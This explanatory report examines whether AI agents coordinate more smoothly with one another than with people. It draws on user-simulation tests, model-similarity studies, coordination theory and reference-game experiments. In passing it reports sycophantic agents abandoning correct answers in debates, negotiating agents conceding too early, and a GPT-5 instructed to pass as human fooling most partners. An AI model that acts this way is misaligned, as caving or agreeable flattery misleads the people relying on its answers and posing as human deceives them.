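# Do AI agents converge more smoothly with one another than with humans, and how can we test it?

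## The claim and the terms it needs

An AI agent is a program that uses a language model to pursue a goal on someone's behalf, such as answering a customer, booking a flight or writing software. Before releasing a customer-service agent, companies commonly test it by having a second language model play the customer. *Simulations*, an article by Sierra, a company that sells such agents, describes a test in which one model acts as the agent, another plays a customer who wants, say, to exchange a product without a receipt or apply for a mortgage, and a third grades the conversation on whether the customer achieved the goal and whether the agent followed company procedure. Sierra's software drafts the test cases from a client's manuals and old transcripts, and Sierra says its clients run over 35,000 tests a day.

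A high success rate in such tests may not carry over to real customers. In *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks*, Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2026) found that one agent succeeded on 63.6% of tasks when people played the customer and on up to 77.8% when models did. Poor imitation of customers could by itself explain that difference. A more general possibility is that AI agents get along more easily with one another than with people because they are so much alike. If so, tests and forecasts that involve only models will tend to underestimate friction.

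### Three claims in one

Smoothness means how readily an interaction reaches agreement or success. Researchers measure it by accuracy, speed, lack of dispute, or the number of repairs, which are turns spent clearing up a misunderstanding. Two agents that immediately agree on a wrong answer are fast but inaccurate, so a finding about smoothness means little unless we know the measure. Pairing means whether an interaction is human-human, human-AI or AI-AI. These two terms divide the hypothesis into three claims.

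1. AI-AI interaction is smoother than human-AI interaction on the same task.
2. AI-AI interaction is smoother than human-human interaction on the same task.
3. The cause is similarity: two AI agents do well together because they are alike, beyond what each would bring to any partner.

A company that replaces real customers with simulated ones compares AI-AI interaction only with human-AI interaction. It doesn't find out how the same customers would have managed with a human clerk. Mixed pairs may struggle while pairs of people and pairs of models both do well. AI-AI interaction would then be smoother than human-AI interaction but no smoother than human-human interaction.

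Showing that similarity is the cause takes more than ranking the pairings. In a hypothetical example, human pairs succeed 60 times in 100, mixed pairs 70 times and AI pairs 80 times. AI pairs do best, but similarity isn't needed to explain the result, because each model adds ten points whoever its partner is. If mixed pairs instead succeed only 60 times and the other figures stay the same, replacing one person with a model gains nothing, but replacing the second gains twenty points. Something about pairing two models must then matter. The similarity effect is the part of smoothness that arises because the partners are alike. The extra gain suggests such an effect but doesn't prove it, since two models may have other things in common, such as having nothing to lose.

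Kandra, Demberg and Koller (2025) built a collection of conversations between language models and found that the partners' sentence structures grew more similar as they talked. Human speakers adapt to each other too, so this finding supports the hypothesis only if models adapt faster or further than people do. Similar agents can also coordinate badly. When Anthropic had teams of its Claude models write games together, the share of proposed code changes that were merged into the shared program fell as teams grew from 10 to 80 agents, steeply for Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6, though the newer Sonnet 5 kept its share high.

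### What language models are and what they have in common

A language model is a neural network, a large web of simple calculating units, that has learned to continue text. It assigns a probability to every possible next word or word fragment, based on the text so far. Software then picks one, adds it to the text and repeats the step. The network stores what it has learned in its weights, the numbers that set how strongly one unit influences another.

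Developers make such a model in two main stages, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026). In pretraining, they feed the network billions or trillions of examples, and an algorithm adjusts the weights to reduce its errors. This takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips and produces a base model, which has broad knowledge but no consistent style. In post-training, developers turn the base model into something like a helpful assistant. They may train it further on selected examples or use reinforcement learning, which rewards some outputs and penalises others. In mathematics or programming, a computer can check the answer and issue the reward. For most conversation, the reward is based on human raters' preferences, and developers call this reinforcement learning from human feedback.

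To make an agent, developers surround the model with scaffolding, which is software that gives it tools, a memory and perhaps a web browser, and lets it take many steps with little supervision. To simulate a customer, they need only a persona prompt, a written instruction that tells the model whom to play. One persona prompt in *Is this the real life?* (Zhou, Su and colleagues, 2024) begins "Imagine you are Eli Dawson", places Dawson at a party with a stranger and gives him a goal, such as finding a mutual friend. A model that plays the human side of a test in this way is called a user simulator. The prompt doesn't change the model's weights, so the agent and the simulated customer may be the same network with different instructions.

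Giving agents different personas does not ensure that they behave differently. Wu, Peng and colleagues (2026), in *LLM-Based Social Simulations Require a Boundary*, cite an evacuation simulation in which personas made a difference at the group level but individual agents still moved in surprisingly similar ways. They attribute this similarity to training, because a model trained to predict text does best by favouring common phrasings over rare ones, and so drifts towards what they call an "average persona".

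Models from one developer or lineage form a model family and share much of their training. Models from rival developers also have a lot in common. Most use the transformer, a network design that learns which parts of a text bear on which others. Much of their training data also overlaps. OpenAI, Google, Anthropic, Nvidia, Meta and Amazon have all trained on Common Crawl, an archive of billions of web pages, according to an investigation by The Atlantic summarised in PPC Land's *Common Crawl supplies paywalled content to AI companies despite publisher objections*. Training on human ratings is the dominant form of post-training for commercial models, and *Do LLM Agents Negotiate Rationally* (2026) points to evidence that these ratings favour answers that sound agreeable.

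Models also learn from text that other models wrote. Developers do this deliberately in distillation, where they train a weaker model on the outputs of a stronger one. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) describes the method as legitimate and widely used, but accuses three Chinese laboratories, DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax, of using some 24,000 fraudulent accounts to draw over 16 million exchanges from Claude. It can also happen by accident, when developers collect recent web text that includes the output of other developers' models. Pew Research Center's *How much of the internet is written with AI* (2026) tested almost half a million English-language pages from Common Crawl with a program that detects AI-written text. In the July 2026 snapshot, it found signs of AI authorship on over a third of the pages published since the release of ChatGPT in November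 2022.

Researchers disagree about how alike all this makes the models. Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025), in *Artificial Hivemind*, gave open-ended requests to more than 70 models and found that different developers' models gave strikingly similar answers, sometimes with identical phrases. Asked to describe a line of phone cases, DeepSeek-V3 and OpenAI's GPT-4o both wrote "Elevate your iPhone with our". Jiang and colleagues suggested shared data or machine-written training text as possible causes, but they couldn't check because developers keep their training secret. Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026), in *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind*, re-examined the evidence and also found that answers were concentrated. Asked for a metaphor about time, 15 models from three developers offered a river in 80.5% of 750 answers. But neither team gave the request to people,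 who may well choose a river too. Part of the measured similarity also comes from answering the same question. Between 20% and 32% of answer pairs that expressed different ideas still passed the original study's threshold for convergence.

So there is good evidence that models resemble one another in open-ended writing, but these two studies provide no evidence that they do so more than people. The comparison is firmer where human data exist. Wu and colleagues report that in a game where each player tries to guess two-thirds of the average guess, GPT-4 favoured the same numbers as human players (33, 50 and 66) but chose other numbers far less often than they did.

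### Rival explanations

If an experiment does find AI pairs smoother than the alternatives, at least five explanations are open.

- Two models share knowledge and habits from overlapping training, so each tends to read an ambiguous phrase as the other meant it.
- Post-training has made models agreeable, so they give way where a person would hold out.
- Models are more competent at the task than the people they replace, and would do well with any partner.
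- Models that play people lack the private information and the stakes that make human dealings hard.
- Models recognise their own kind and treat it better than they treat people, which is a form of in-group preference.

The causal claim attributes smoother convergence to shared knowledge and habits. Recognition also depends on likeness, but it works through favour rather than mutual understanding, and a false belief that the partner is similar could trigger it equally well. Agreeableness, competence and a lack of stakes could each produce smooth AI-AI interaction between models that had nothing else in common. Distinguishing these five explanations requires experiments that vary one factor while holding the others constant.

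Agreeableness is a plausible explanation for smooth convergence between agents. *Do LLM Agents Negotiate Rationally* offers it as a possible reason why negotiating agents concede too early. In *Peacemaker or Troublemaker*, Yao, Shang and colleagues (2025) studied debates between agents and defined sycophancy as putting harmony ahead of the agent's task. When two copies of Llama 3.3 70B debated commonsense questions and only one began with the right answer, 86% of the debates failed to end with both on that answer. Some of those debates ended in continued disagreement, so the figure counts more than caving in. Still, the pair's accuracy was 83.7%, slightly below the 85.0% that one copy achieved alone. If we measured smoothness by lack of dispute, an agent that dropped a correct answer would improve the score.

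The 2024 experiment with Eli Dawson and other characters shows how much private information can matter. Zhou and colleagues ran the same social scenarios in three ways, using GPT-3.5 and Mixtral, both now old models. In the first version, a single model was given both characters' goals and wrote the whole conversation. In the second, two agents each knew only their own character's goals and secrets. The third also used two agents, but each could see the other's information. GPT-4 scored how far the characters achieved their goals, and the scores were significantly higher in the first and third versions. In bargaining scenarios, the characters always struck a deal when one model wrote both parts, while separate agents tended to walk away if a deal looked unlikely. The same model produced both sides in every version, so similarity between the two sides cannot explain the difference.

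Low scores, like high ones, can reflect the simulated user's competence rather than its realism. The customer-service agent succeeded less often with a few small models tuned to imitate users than it did with people. In their 2026 study, Zhou and colleagues attributed this to the models' trouble following complicated instructions, not to greater realism.

### Stand-ins for people and agents in earnest

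Whether unusual smoothness is a fault depends on what the models are used for. In many settings they stand in for people, as simulated customers or simulated populations. Companies such as Simile, Aaru and Artificial Societies use simulated populations to predict how people will respond to a change or a message. According to Shaastra's *How AI agents societies evolve*, Artificial Societies refined its own investor pitch on simulated investors. If the simulated investors are easier to persuade than real ones, the simulation is wrong, whatever the reason.

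*Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) notes that language-model agents are easier to compare with people than the simple programs of earlier simulations, because they converse in ordinary language and can take on different personas. *AI Agents Alone Are Not (Yet) Sufficient for Social Simulation* (2026) argues that human-like behaviour in each exchange does not make the simulated society valid. Developers check that agents stay in role and sound plausible, but a scientific simulation also needs them to reach decisions the way people do. Wu and colleagues reviewed 21 simulation studies and found that only 14 compared their results with a human benchmark. All 14 compared average behaviour, but only nine compared its spread, and most of those nine found less variety among agents than among people. Wu and colleagues would still accept such simulations for studying broad collective patterns,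 provided the averages match. Simulations are less promising for studying how quickly a group agrees, because parties who start out thinking alike agree easily.

In other settings, agents have real dealings with one another, each on behalf of a person or a firm. Asterisk's *What To Expect When You're Expecting (A World of Multi-Agent Systems)* describes the long-term hope that agents will delegate to one another, review one another and negotiate with outside systems. *More is different when AI agents work together, study suggests*, from City St George's, reports that systems of several agents already operate in finance, energy, defence and social media, while most safety tests still examine one model at a time. These dealings do not have to resemble human ones, so their smoothness may be good or bad depending on the result. Two calendar agents that fix a meeting in two messages save everybody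 time. A purchasing agent that takes the seller's first offer is just as smooth but costs its owner money, and a reviewing agent with the same blind spots as the agent that wrote the code will miss the same mistakes.

The same test can move from one category to the other. If customers start sending their own agents to claim refunds, a model on the customer's side no longer stands in for a human. The success rate that was too high as a forecast for human callers could then be about right, if the test gives the model the aims and private information a real customer would give their agent.

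## What theory predicts when two agents are alike

Suppose two agents must each pick one of several options without communicating, and they succeed only if they pick the same one. Two friends who lose each other in a shop face this problem, as do two programs that exchange dates without having agreed whether the day or the month comes first. If we know how often each agent picks each option, we can calculate how often they will succeed.

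### The chance of a match

Number the options 1 to k. One agent picks them with probabilities p₁ to pₖ, and the other with probabilities q₁ to qₖ. If they choose independently, both pick option 1 with probability p₁ × q₁, both pick option 2 with probability p₂ × q₂, and so on. The chance of a match is the sum of these products:

p₁q₁ + p₂q₂ + … + pₖqₖ

In an invented example, a model picks among three options with probabilities 0.8, 0.1 and 0.1, and people pick among them with probabilities 0.3, 0.5 and 0.2. Two copies of the model choose the same option 66% of the time (0.64 + 0.01 + 0.01), two people 38% of the time (0.09 + 0.25 + 0.04), and a person and a model 31% of the time (0.24 + 0.05 + 0.02).

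Consistency and likeness both affect these figures. Consistency is how strongly one party concentrates on its favourite options. Its measure is the sum of the party's squared probabilities, which is 0.66 for the model and 0.38 for people. Likeness is how far two parties favour the same options. Its measure is the cosine of their two lists of probabilities, which is 0 when they have no option in common and 1 when the lists are identical. The chance of a match equals the likeness multiplied by the square root of the product of the two consistencies. The model and people match with probability 0.31, so their likeness is 0.31 / √(0.66 × 0.38), or about 0.62.

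In this example, the two people are as alike as the two copies. Each pair shares a single list of probabilities, so each pair has a likeness of 1. The copies match more often only because the model chooses more consistently than the people do. Low likeness reduces matching only in the mixed pair. Two copies of a model that chose each of the three options with equal probability would also have a likeness of 1, but they would match only a third of the time.

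The human probabilities may also come from a mix of people who each choose very consistently. If 30% of people always pick the first option, 50% the second and 20% the third, each person would match an exact copy of themselves every time. It is therefore fairer to compare two different people with two different models than with two copies of one model.

Replacing one person with a model lowers the success rate by seven points here, and replacing the second raises it by 35. In the earlier example of 60, 60 and 80 successes, a larger gain from the second replacement suggested a similarity effect. But in a matching game, that pattern appears whenever people and models have different habits, even if models have no special rapport with one another. The success rates of the two same-kind pairs always add up to at least twice the mixed pair's rate. The excess, here 66 + 38 − 2 × 31 = 42 points,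 equals the sum of the squared differences between the two lists.

Matching habits can also make agreement faster. If each pair keeps trying until it agrees, with both partners choosing afresh each time, the copies need 1.5 attempts on average, two people need 2.6 and the mixed pair needs 3.2. Real partners can learn from a failed attempt or ask each other, so conversation should narrow these gaps.

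A probability of 0.8 for one option is plausible. Among the single-metaphor answers that Schaeffer and colleagues collected from models, 85.1% compared time to a river, so two answers picked at random would both do so about 72% of the time.

### When success means choosing differently

In an anti-coordination game, the players gain by choosing different actions. Two agents that divide up a list of tasks are playing one, since they waste effort if both start on the same task. The chance of success is one minus the chance that both choose the same action.

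| Pairing | Success when they must match | Success when they must differ |
|---|---|---|
| Two copies of the model | 66% | 34% |
| Two people | 38% | 62% |
| One person and one model | 31% | 69% |

The ranking reverses although nobody's habits have changed, so the reversal can help distinguish likeness from competence. The copies could raise their success to 67% by choosing evenly at random. To do better, they would need something that tells them apart, such as a number or a role. *Do LLMs Beat Nash?* (Sinishaw, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) reports that several small models did very badly at games of this kind when they played against copies of themselves.

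### How an agent can anticipate its partner

So far the agents have followed fixed habits. An agent that thinks about its partner may do better, depending on what it knows.

The economist Thomas Schelling asked where two people should go if they have lost each other in New York and cannot communicate. If each expects the other to think of Grand Central Station, they will meet there. The station is a focal point, an option that separate agents choose because it stands out. The two people need to notice the same features and expect each other to notice them, but they don't need to be alike in other ways.

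In the philosopher David Lewis's account, a convention is an arbitrary practice, such as driving on the left, that people keep up because they expect others to do the same. To use one, an agent must know which practice its partner follows, but it doesn't need to know how the partner thinks. Two agents that reason identically can still collide if one learned to drive in Britain and the other in France.

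Superrationality, an idea from the cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter, demands much more, because an agent must know that its partner reasons exactly as it does, so that it can predict the partner's choice from its own. In the prisoner's dilemma, each player does better by betraying the other, whatever the other does, but both do better if they both cooperate than if they both betray. Superrational players ignore the outcomes in which their choices differ, so they cooperate. But this reasoning doesn't help when several options are equally good. Two perfect reasoners trying to pick the same lever out of ten identical ones will both conclude that any lever will do, so they will match only a tenth of the time.

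Two language-model agents can come closer to Hofstadter's condition than two people can, because they may run on the same network. But they still have different instructions, and their outputs are partly random. People and models can share focal points and conventions, since models learn from human writing. These favour AI pairs only if models share some with one another that they don't share with people.

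### Agents that learned only from each other

Experiments with an older kind of agent showed that machines can develop such conventions. These agents start out knowing nothing and learn entirely through reinforcement learning. In self-play, each agent's partner is a copy of itself, so the two can settle on any code that works for them.

Carroll, Shah and colleagues (2019), in *On the Utility of Learning about Humans for Human-AI Coordination*, studied this in a simplified version of the video game *Overcooked*, in which two cooks make and serve onion soup. They recorded pairs of people in five kitchens and trained two imitation models on separate halves of the recordings. One model became the training partner for a new agent, and the other stood in for people during tests.

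Self-play agents scored very well together and far worse with the stand-in. To find out how much of that drop came from the stand-in's weaker play, Carroll and colleagues trained another agent directly with the stand-in. That pair scored lower than two self-play agents but far higher than a self-play agent paired with the stand-in. So the stand-in's weaker play explained only part of the drop, and the rest came from the self-play agents coordinating poorly with it.

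In one kitchen, agents trained by self-play used only the top pot and waited there while a person filled the other pot. In another, they moved in only one direction around the kitchen and kept bumping into people until the people gave way.

Carroll and colleagues then recruited 60 people online. The agent that had trained with imitated humans did better with them than the self-play agents in three kitchens and about as well in the other two. The team excluded 41 games in which people had not tried to cooperate. The overall differences between the agents were statistically significant with or without those games, but when they were included, the lead over plain self-play was not quite significant (p = 0.06). The effect was weaker than in simulation, perhaps because real people learned to work around the agents' habits.

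*"Other-Play" for Zero-Shot Coordination* (Hu, Lerer and colleagues, 2020) reports a steeper drop in Hanabi, a cooperative card game with a maximum score of 25. Players see everyone's cards except their own and give one another hints about colour and number. Self-play agents averaged 23.97 points with their training partners, but only 2.52 in cross-play with agents from other training runs. One agent hinted at a particular colour to mean "discard your first card", while its new partner took the hint to mean "play your second". In terms of the calculation above, each agent was highly consistent but unlike the agents from other runs.

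Their remedy, Other-Play, shuffles the names of the colours separately for each agent during training, so that a code tied to one colour stops working. The agent maximises the average of J(π¹, φ(π²)), where J is the team's score, π¹ and π² are the two players' strategies, and φ is a random relabelling that leaves the rules unchanged. Hu and colleagues illustrate this with ten levers that pay only if both players pull the same one. Nine pay one point and the tenth pays 0.9, so only the tenth stands out. Two strangers who both choose it earn 0.9, while guessing among the other nine earns 0.11 on average. Self-play agents never settle on the 0.9 lever, because they can agree during training on one that pays a full point.

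In Hanabi, Other-Play raised the cross-play score from 2.52 to 15.32, and to 22.07 when the agents also had to learn to predict which of their cards were playable.

Twenty members of a board-game club then played one game with each of two agents. They averaged 15.75 points with the Other-Play agent and 9.15 with a self-play agent. The self-play agent had scored 20.99 with agents that differed from it only in the random starting point of their training, so its score with similarly trained agents was a poor predictor of its score with people.

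Language models learn from human writing before they meet another agent, so they won't necessarily develop private codes of this kind. *Coding Agents Are Zero-Shot Coordinators* (Chirra, Nakahashi and colleagues, 2026) compared both kinds of system in a newer version of *Overcooked*. In one kitchen, when agents played with partners from another run, average scores fell from 172 to 36 for self-play and from 149 to 47 for Other-Play. Scores for programs written by GPT-6 Astra fell only from 198 to 191, though the instructions had asked the model to prepare for unfamiliar partners. The older experiments show that agents can work well together and badly with people, but they don't show that language models do.

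### How alike current models are

Two accurate models will agree on most questions because both are right, so researchers often compare their mistakes. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) did this in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, using two public collections of multiple-choice results. In the collection covering 71 models, when two models both answered wrongly, they gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time, while random picking would give 33%. In the other, covering 349 models, the figures were 42% and 13%. These comparisons somewhat overstate how alike the models are, because some wrong answers are tempting to people as well as models.

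In the larger collection, models from the same company agreed on errors about seven percentage points more often than other pairs, and models with the same base architecture did so about eight points more often. More accurate models also shared more errors, even after Kim and colleagues controlled for company and architecture. In *Cross-LLM Consistency in Inference*, Lou, Yan and colleagues (2026) found a similar pattern inside the networks. When different open models predicted the same word, they often relied on the same combinations of words in the prompt, and more advanced models did so more.

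Later work confirms that models from the same family make more similar errors than models from different families, but not by much. Chen (2026), in *When Does Combining Language Models Help?*, tested 15 models on a mixture of standard questions and found an average error correlation of 0.53 within families and 0.46 across them. On a harder test, the figures were 0.40 and 0.38. Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, judged errors from the models' internal activity instead of their written answers, and found 0.36 within families and 0.26 across them. Replacing a copy with a rival developer's model therefore removes only part of the similarity.

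The hypothesis also requires models to be more alike than people are. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, asked nine models from seven families to judge how pairs of sentences relate, for example whether one follows from the other. Kohli converted the correlation between their errors into a number of independent votes, using the formula k / (1 + (k − 1)φ), where k is the number of judges and φ their average correlation. With a correlation of 0.39, the nine models were equivalent to 2.2 independent votes. Across three sets of questions, the result was 2.2 to 2.5 for models and 4.0 to 5.8 for human annotators. Kohli treated the majority answer of 100 people as correct, so any reading that models shared but most people rejected counted as a shared error. This suits the present question, because such readings would make it harder for a human and a model working together to converge.

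*The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) found an average correlation of 0.77 between the forecasting errors of GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 questions. Among human forecasters, 0.1 to 0.3 is typical, but that range comes from earlier research, so the comparison is rough. Kim and colleagues cite a study by Wenger and Kenett in which models' responses to creative tasks resembled one another much more than people's did.

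The Artificial Hivemind study is weaker evidence of convergence than its headline figures suggest. Jiang and colleagues scored how similar in meaning answers to the same open-ended request were. Answers from one model had an average similarity above 0.8 in 79% of cases, and answers from different models averaged between 0.71 and 0.82. But part of that similarity comes from answering the same request. Schaeffer and colleagues estimate that answers with different ideas typically score 0.70 to 0.72. Some convergence remains, since pairs of answers in the original data passed 0.8 two to three times as often as pairs with different ideas.

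### Why alike answers can still lead to friction

These measurements mostly concern questions that models can reason about. Coordination often depends on arbitrary details instead, and models that otherwise give similar answers may differ on those. Hayler, Chirra and colleagues had one model use a lamp to tell another whether it had seen a cat or a dog (*Zero-Shot Coordination among LLM Agents*, 2026). Gemini 3 Pro lit the lamp for a cat, GPT-5.2 took the light to mean a dog, and each justified its own reading as the usual one.

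Being alike also does not give one agent information that only the other has. If a customer's agent leaves out the order number, the shop's agent cannot guess it, even if both run on the same model.

When interests conflict, sharing a disposition can make agreement harder. Two copies of a negotiator that always demands 60% of the gains will never reach a deal, while the same negotiator will settle at once with a partner that accepts 40%. Two copies of a negotiator that accepts 40% would also settle easily, but they would do so because each is agreeable enough to settle with almost anyone, rather than because they are alike.

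Agents that rank things alike also compete for the same things. Kim and colleagues simulated 20 firms that each used a randomly chosen model to rank applicants for the same job and interviewed the top quarter. The models largely agreed, so the firms pursued many of the same people, and about 20% of applicants got no interview anywhere. Independent random rankings would have excluded almost nobody.

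## Experiments that put people and models through the same task

The most direct test of the hypothesis is to give human pairs, mixed pairs and AI pairs the same task. Several teams have used a reference game, in which one partner, the director, describes a picture and the other, the matcher, has to pick it out of a set. When people play repeatedly with the same pictures, they usually develop shared short names for them, called conventions.

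### Naming ambiguous figures

In *LLMs and people both learn to form conventions*, Jones, Lombardi and colleagues (2026) paired students with each other or with OpenAI's GPT-5, and paired GPT-5 with copies of itself. Each pair saw the same ten tangrams, vaguely human figures made of simple geometric shapes, for 50 turns. Each figure was the target once in each of five ten-turn blocks. On each turn, the director sent one message, the matcher chose a figure without replying, and both then saw whether the choice was right and which figure had been the target. The partners swapped roles after every turn.

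GPT-5 received the same instructions as the students, plus directions for formatting its answers. Nobody told the students whether their partner was a person or a model, and those paired with GPT-5 waited a random time before starting, to imitate the search for a human partner. Of 168 students, 109 finished. Some of the others dropped out because they or their partner lost connection.

| Pairing | Accuracy at the start | Accuracy at the end | Words per description |
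|---|---|---|---|
| Two people | 81% | 93% | 20, falling to 6 |
| One person and GPT-5 | 54% | about 70% | falling to about 30 |
| Two copies of GPT-5 | 56% | 99% | 58, falling to 56 |

By the end, pairs of one person and GPT-5 were about 23 points less accurate than human pairs, while pairs of two GPT-5s were about 29 points more accurate than the mixed pairs. The AI pairs were therefore the most accurate, but they took much more effort than human pairs, still writing 56 words where two people needed six.

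Human and AI pairs also used different kinds of descriptions. Jones and colleagues had a smaller model, GPT-5-mini, sort the descriptions into analogies, such as "the ice skater", and geometric accounts of triangles and angles. In human pairs, 68% were analogies and 12% were geometric. In AI pairs, 5% were analogies, 38% were geometric and 57% combined the two. In human-AI pairs, 24% were analogies.

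To see whether partners were settling on names, the team compared each description of a figure with the previous one and calculated the fraction of distinct words that appeared in both. This overlap rose from about 0.23 to 0.43 in human pairs but only to 0.3 in mixed pairs. It was highest throughout in AI pairs, which ended with about twice the overlap of human pairs.

In the first block, no figure had come up before, so the partners had only their own sense of what a description meant. Two copies of the same network understood each other barely more often than a person and a model did. The copies' accuracy jumped to 86% in the second block, when they could draw on earlier descriptions and knew which figure each one belonged to. If they had succeeded simply because they already saw the figures alike, they would have done well in the first block too. Jones and colleagues conclude that the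 models built their conventions during play.

Similarity may still have helped them build those conventions. Jones and colleagues suggest that partners need compatible ways of interpreting the figures before they can develop names together. Another explanation is that a transformer can look back at every earlier message, so one copy can repeat a 58-word description almost verbatim and the other can find the figure it referred to. A person can remember a short name like "the ice skater" but not a description that long. The AI pairs' high overlap and nearly constant description length fit this explanation well.

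When a description worked, the next one stayed closer to it in human pairs, in AI pairs and when a person described figures to GPT-5. When GPT-5 described figures to a person, earlier success made no significant difference, which was part of the trouble in mixed pairs. People also wrote longer messages to GPT-5 than to one another, which may have made it harder to arrive at short names.

### What changed when GPT-5 wrote more like a person

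GPT-5's long geometric descriptions alone could have caused the problem, so in a second experiment Jones and colleagues told the model to use analogies, keep its descriptions very short and shorten them further as the game went on. They compared 39 games with this humanlike version, 39 with the original version and 32 between two people.

The new instructions removed the difference in length, and the mix of analogies and geometry in the descriptions came close to that of human pairs. Accuracy improved slightly over the original version (p = 0.04), but both accuracy and the overlap between successive descriptions remained far below the levels of human pairs. Two copies of GPT-5 with the same instructions did very well together and kept their messages short. But Jones and colleagues had refined the instructions by watching such AI-AI games, so this result is weaker evidence than the others.

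The humanlike version passed for human with 59% of its partners, compared with 12% for the original version and 84% for actual people. So a model can seem human and still be harder to work with than a person. The result also makes it less likely that people in mixed pairs did badly because they recognised a machine and stopped trying.

Three other explanations fit these experiments poorly. Being agreeable does not improve a matcher's score, because only the right figure counts. A simulated negotiation can be too easy because the participants have no real stakes, but the partners in these experiments had no conflicting interests to negotiate. If general competence explained the scores, mixed pairs would have scored between the human pairs' 93% and the AI pairs' 99%, not 70%. The remaining explanation is some form of compatibility, whether in how the partners interpret the figures or in how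 they remember and reuse descriptions.

But the experiments tested only GPT-5, so each AI pair was two copies of the same model, while each human pair was two different people. We therefore can't tell from these results whether GPT-5 would do as well with another developer's model.

### A basket game in which AI pairs got worse

*LVLMs and Humans Ground Differently in Referential Communication* (Zeng, Li and colleagues, 2026) found a different result with a similar game, which used photographs of baskets. An LVLM is a language model that can also process images. The director saw 12 baskets in a certain order and described them one by one. The matcher saw the same baskets mixed with some extra ones and had to recreate the order. Each pair played four rounds with the same baskets, in a new order each round. The partners kept their roles throughout and could chat freely, so a matcher who was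 unsure could ask questions.

The team tested 32 human pairs, 18 pairs of GPT-5.2 copies and 39 mixed pairs. Human pairs improved from 80% to over 90%, using fewer words each round. AI pairs started at 92% and fell to 77%. They used about 1,400 words a round throughout, roughly three times as many as human pairs used in the first round. A human matcher usually answered "got it", while an AI matcher would repeat the whole description, such as "tall open cylindrical hamper-style basket with two small loop handles near the rim".

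Mixed pairs had different problems depending on who gave the descriptions. When GPT-5.2 was the director, accuracy began at 85% and dropped by about 15 points a round. When a person was the director, accuracy was the lowest of any pairing in the first round and did not improve, although these pairs wrote the most words and took the most turns. People rated human partners between 4.25 and 4.88 out of 5 on qualities such as helpfulness and adaptability, while the average ratings for AI partners were mostly below 3.

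Both teams found that mixed pairs did badly and that AI pairs were wordy, but they disagree about whether AI pairs improve with practice. One likely reason is that they used different settings for reasoning, the step in which a model works through a problem before it answers. Jones and colleagues set reasoning to low. Zeng and colleagues switched it off in their main experiment so that the model would reply quickly, but they also tried other settings with AI pairs.

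| Setting for both copies of GPT-5.2 | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 | Round 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No reasoning (main experiment) | 92% | 90% | 84% | 77% |
| No reasoning, simpler instructions | 100% | 83% | 83% | 75% |
| Low reasoning | 100% | 92% | 100% | 92% |
| Medium reasoning | 92% | 92% | 100% | 92% |
| High reasoning | 92% | 92% | 83% | 100% |

Every row except the top one rests on only one or two games, and in a single game one misplaced basket lowers accuracy by eight points. Still, pairs that reasoned finished at 92% or higher, while pairs that did not reason finished at about 76%. Because accuracy never rose steadily, Zeng and colleagues saw no sign of growing mutual understanding in any of these runs. But a pair that starts at 92% or 100% has almost no room to improve.

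In the transcripts, the models seem to lose track of the task. AI directors sometimes described baskets in the wrong order after the first round, or described the wrong basket. The tangram game required much less tracking because the screen marked a single target each turn and revealed the answer immediately afterwards, whereas partners in the basket game got feedback only between rounds. Accuracy may therefore have fallen more because the models kept track of a long task poorly than because they couldn't agree on names.

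The type of picture may also matter. A long literal description is often enough to identify a photograph of a basket (accuracy was 92% in the first round), so AI pairs had little need for conventions. Tangrams are hard to describe literally, so AI pairs had much more to gain from remembering what had worked. Swapping roles could also have helped in the tangram game, because each partner had to produce descriptions as well as understand them. Zeng and colleagues' follow-up runs did not vary the roles, the feedback or the type of picture, so the contribution of each is unknown. Accuracy still fell when simpler instructions removed most of the advice on how to communicate, so the advice is unlikely to have caused the drop.

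### A language that neither partner knew

In both games, the partners could use the English they already knew. *Shaping Shared Languages* (Kouwenhoven, Peeperkorn and colleagues, 2025) reduced that advantage with an artificial language. Its words, such as "watopo" and "pikuku", referred to pictures that varied in shape, colour and number, giving 27 combinations. The words initially followed no system, so knowing the word for two green shapes did not help anyone guess the word for three.

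Participants first learned words for 15 of the pictures, then played four rounds of a reference game in which the listener chose among four pictures. They could change the words during the game. Fifteen pairs of people, 15 pairs of copies of Meta's Llama 3 70B and 15 mixed pairs took part. The team told everyone that their partner was human.

Human pairs succeeded on 52% of turns in the first round and 80% in the last. AI pairs' success rate stayed level from the first round on. Mixed pairs improved but reached only 66%, less than either of the other pairings. If people and models differed only in skill, mixed pairs would have scored between the other two. Their lower score is what we would expect if people and models have different habits, and it appeared even though the partners had to establish the vocabulary themselves.

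The model had a large advantage because its instructions included an up-to-date list of words and meanings, while people had to rely on memory. After the initial lessons, Llama matched words to pictures correctly 97% of the time, compared with 47% for people. This advantage may explain why the AI pairs coordinated so early. The study is also small, and Llama 3 is now an old model.

Two copies of Llama often used the same word for several pictures, so only 62% of their words were unique, compared with 84% for human pairs. They also made their words longer. Mixed pairs produced shorter and more varied words, closer to those of human pairs, and Kouwenhoven and colleagues concluded from this that the model had been the more flexible partner. Nine of the 15 people in mixed pairs believed they were playing with another person, but that belief made no significant difference to their success.

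### Changing a partner's mind

Debates, unlike reference games, have no right answer or common goal, so agreement means that somebody gives way. An older experiment shows how the pairings can differ in this setting. In *Testing the Limits of Large Language Models in Debating Humans*, Flamino, Modi and colleagues (2024) ran 37 games in which up to six players discussed which of four diets best combined nutrition with care for the climate. Ten games had only people, ten had only agents and 17 had both. The players talked in private pairs for up to an hour and could change their opinion after each conversation. They earned one point for each person they persuaded and three points for ending up in the largest group. The team preregistered its main analyses, and the people did not know that agents might be playing.

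People changed their opinion after 13% of conversations with other people, but after only 3% of conversations with agents. Agents changed theirs after 32% of conversations with people and 21% of conversations with other agents. In a statistical model that allowed for differences between players and games, the odds that a person would change their mind were about six times higher with a human partner than with an agent.

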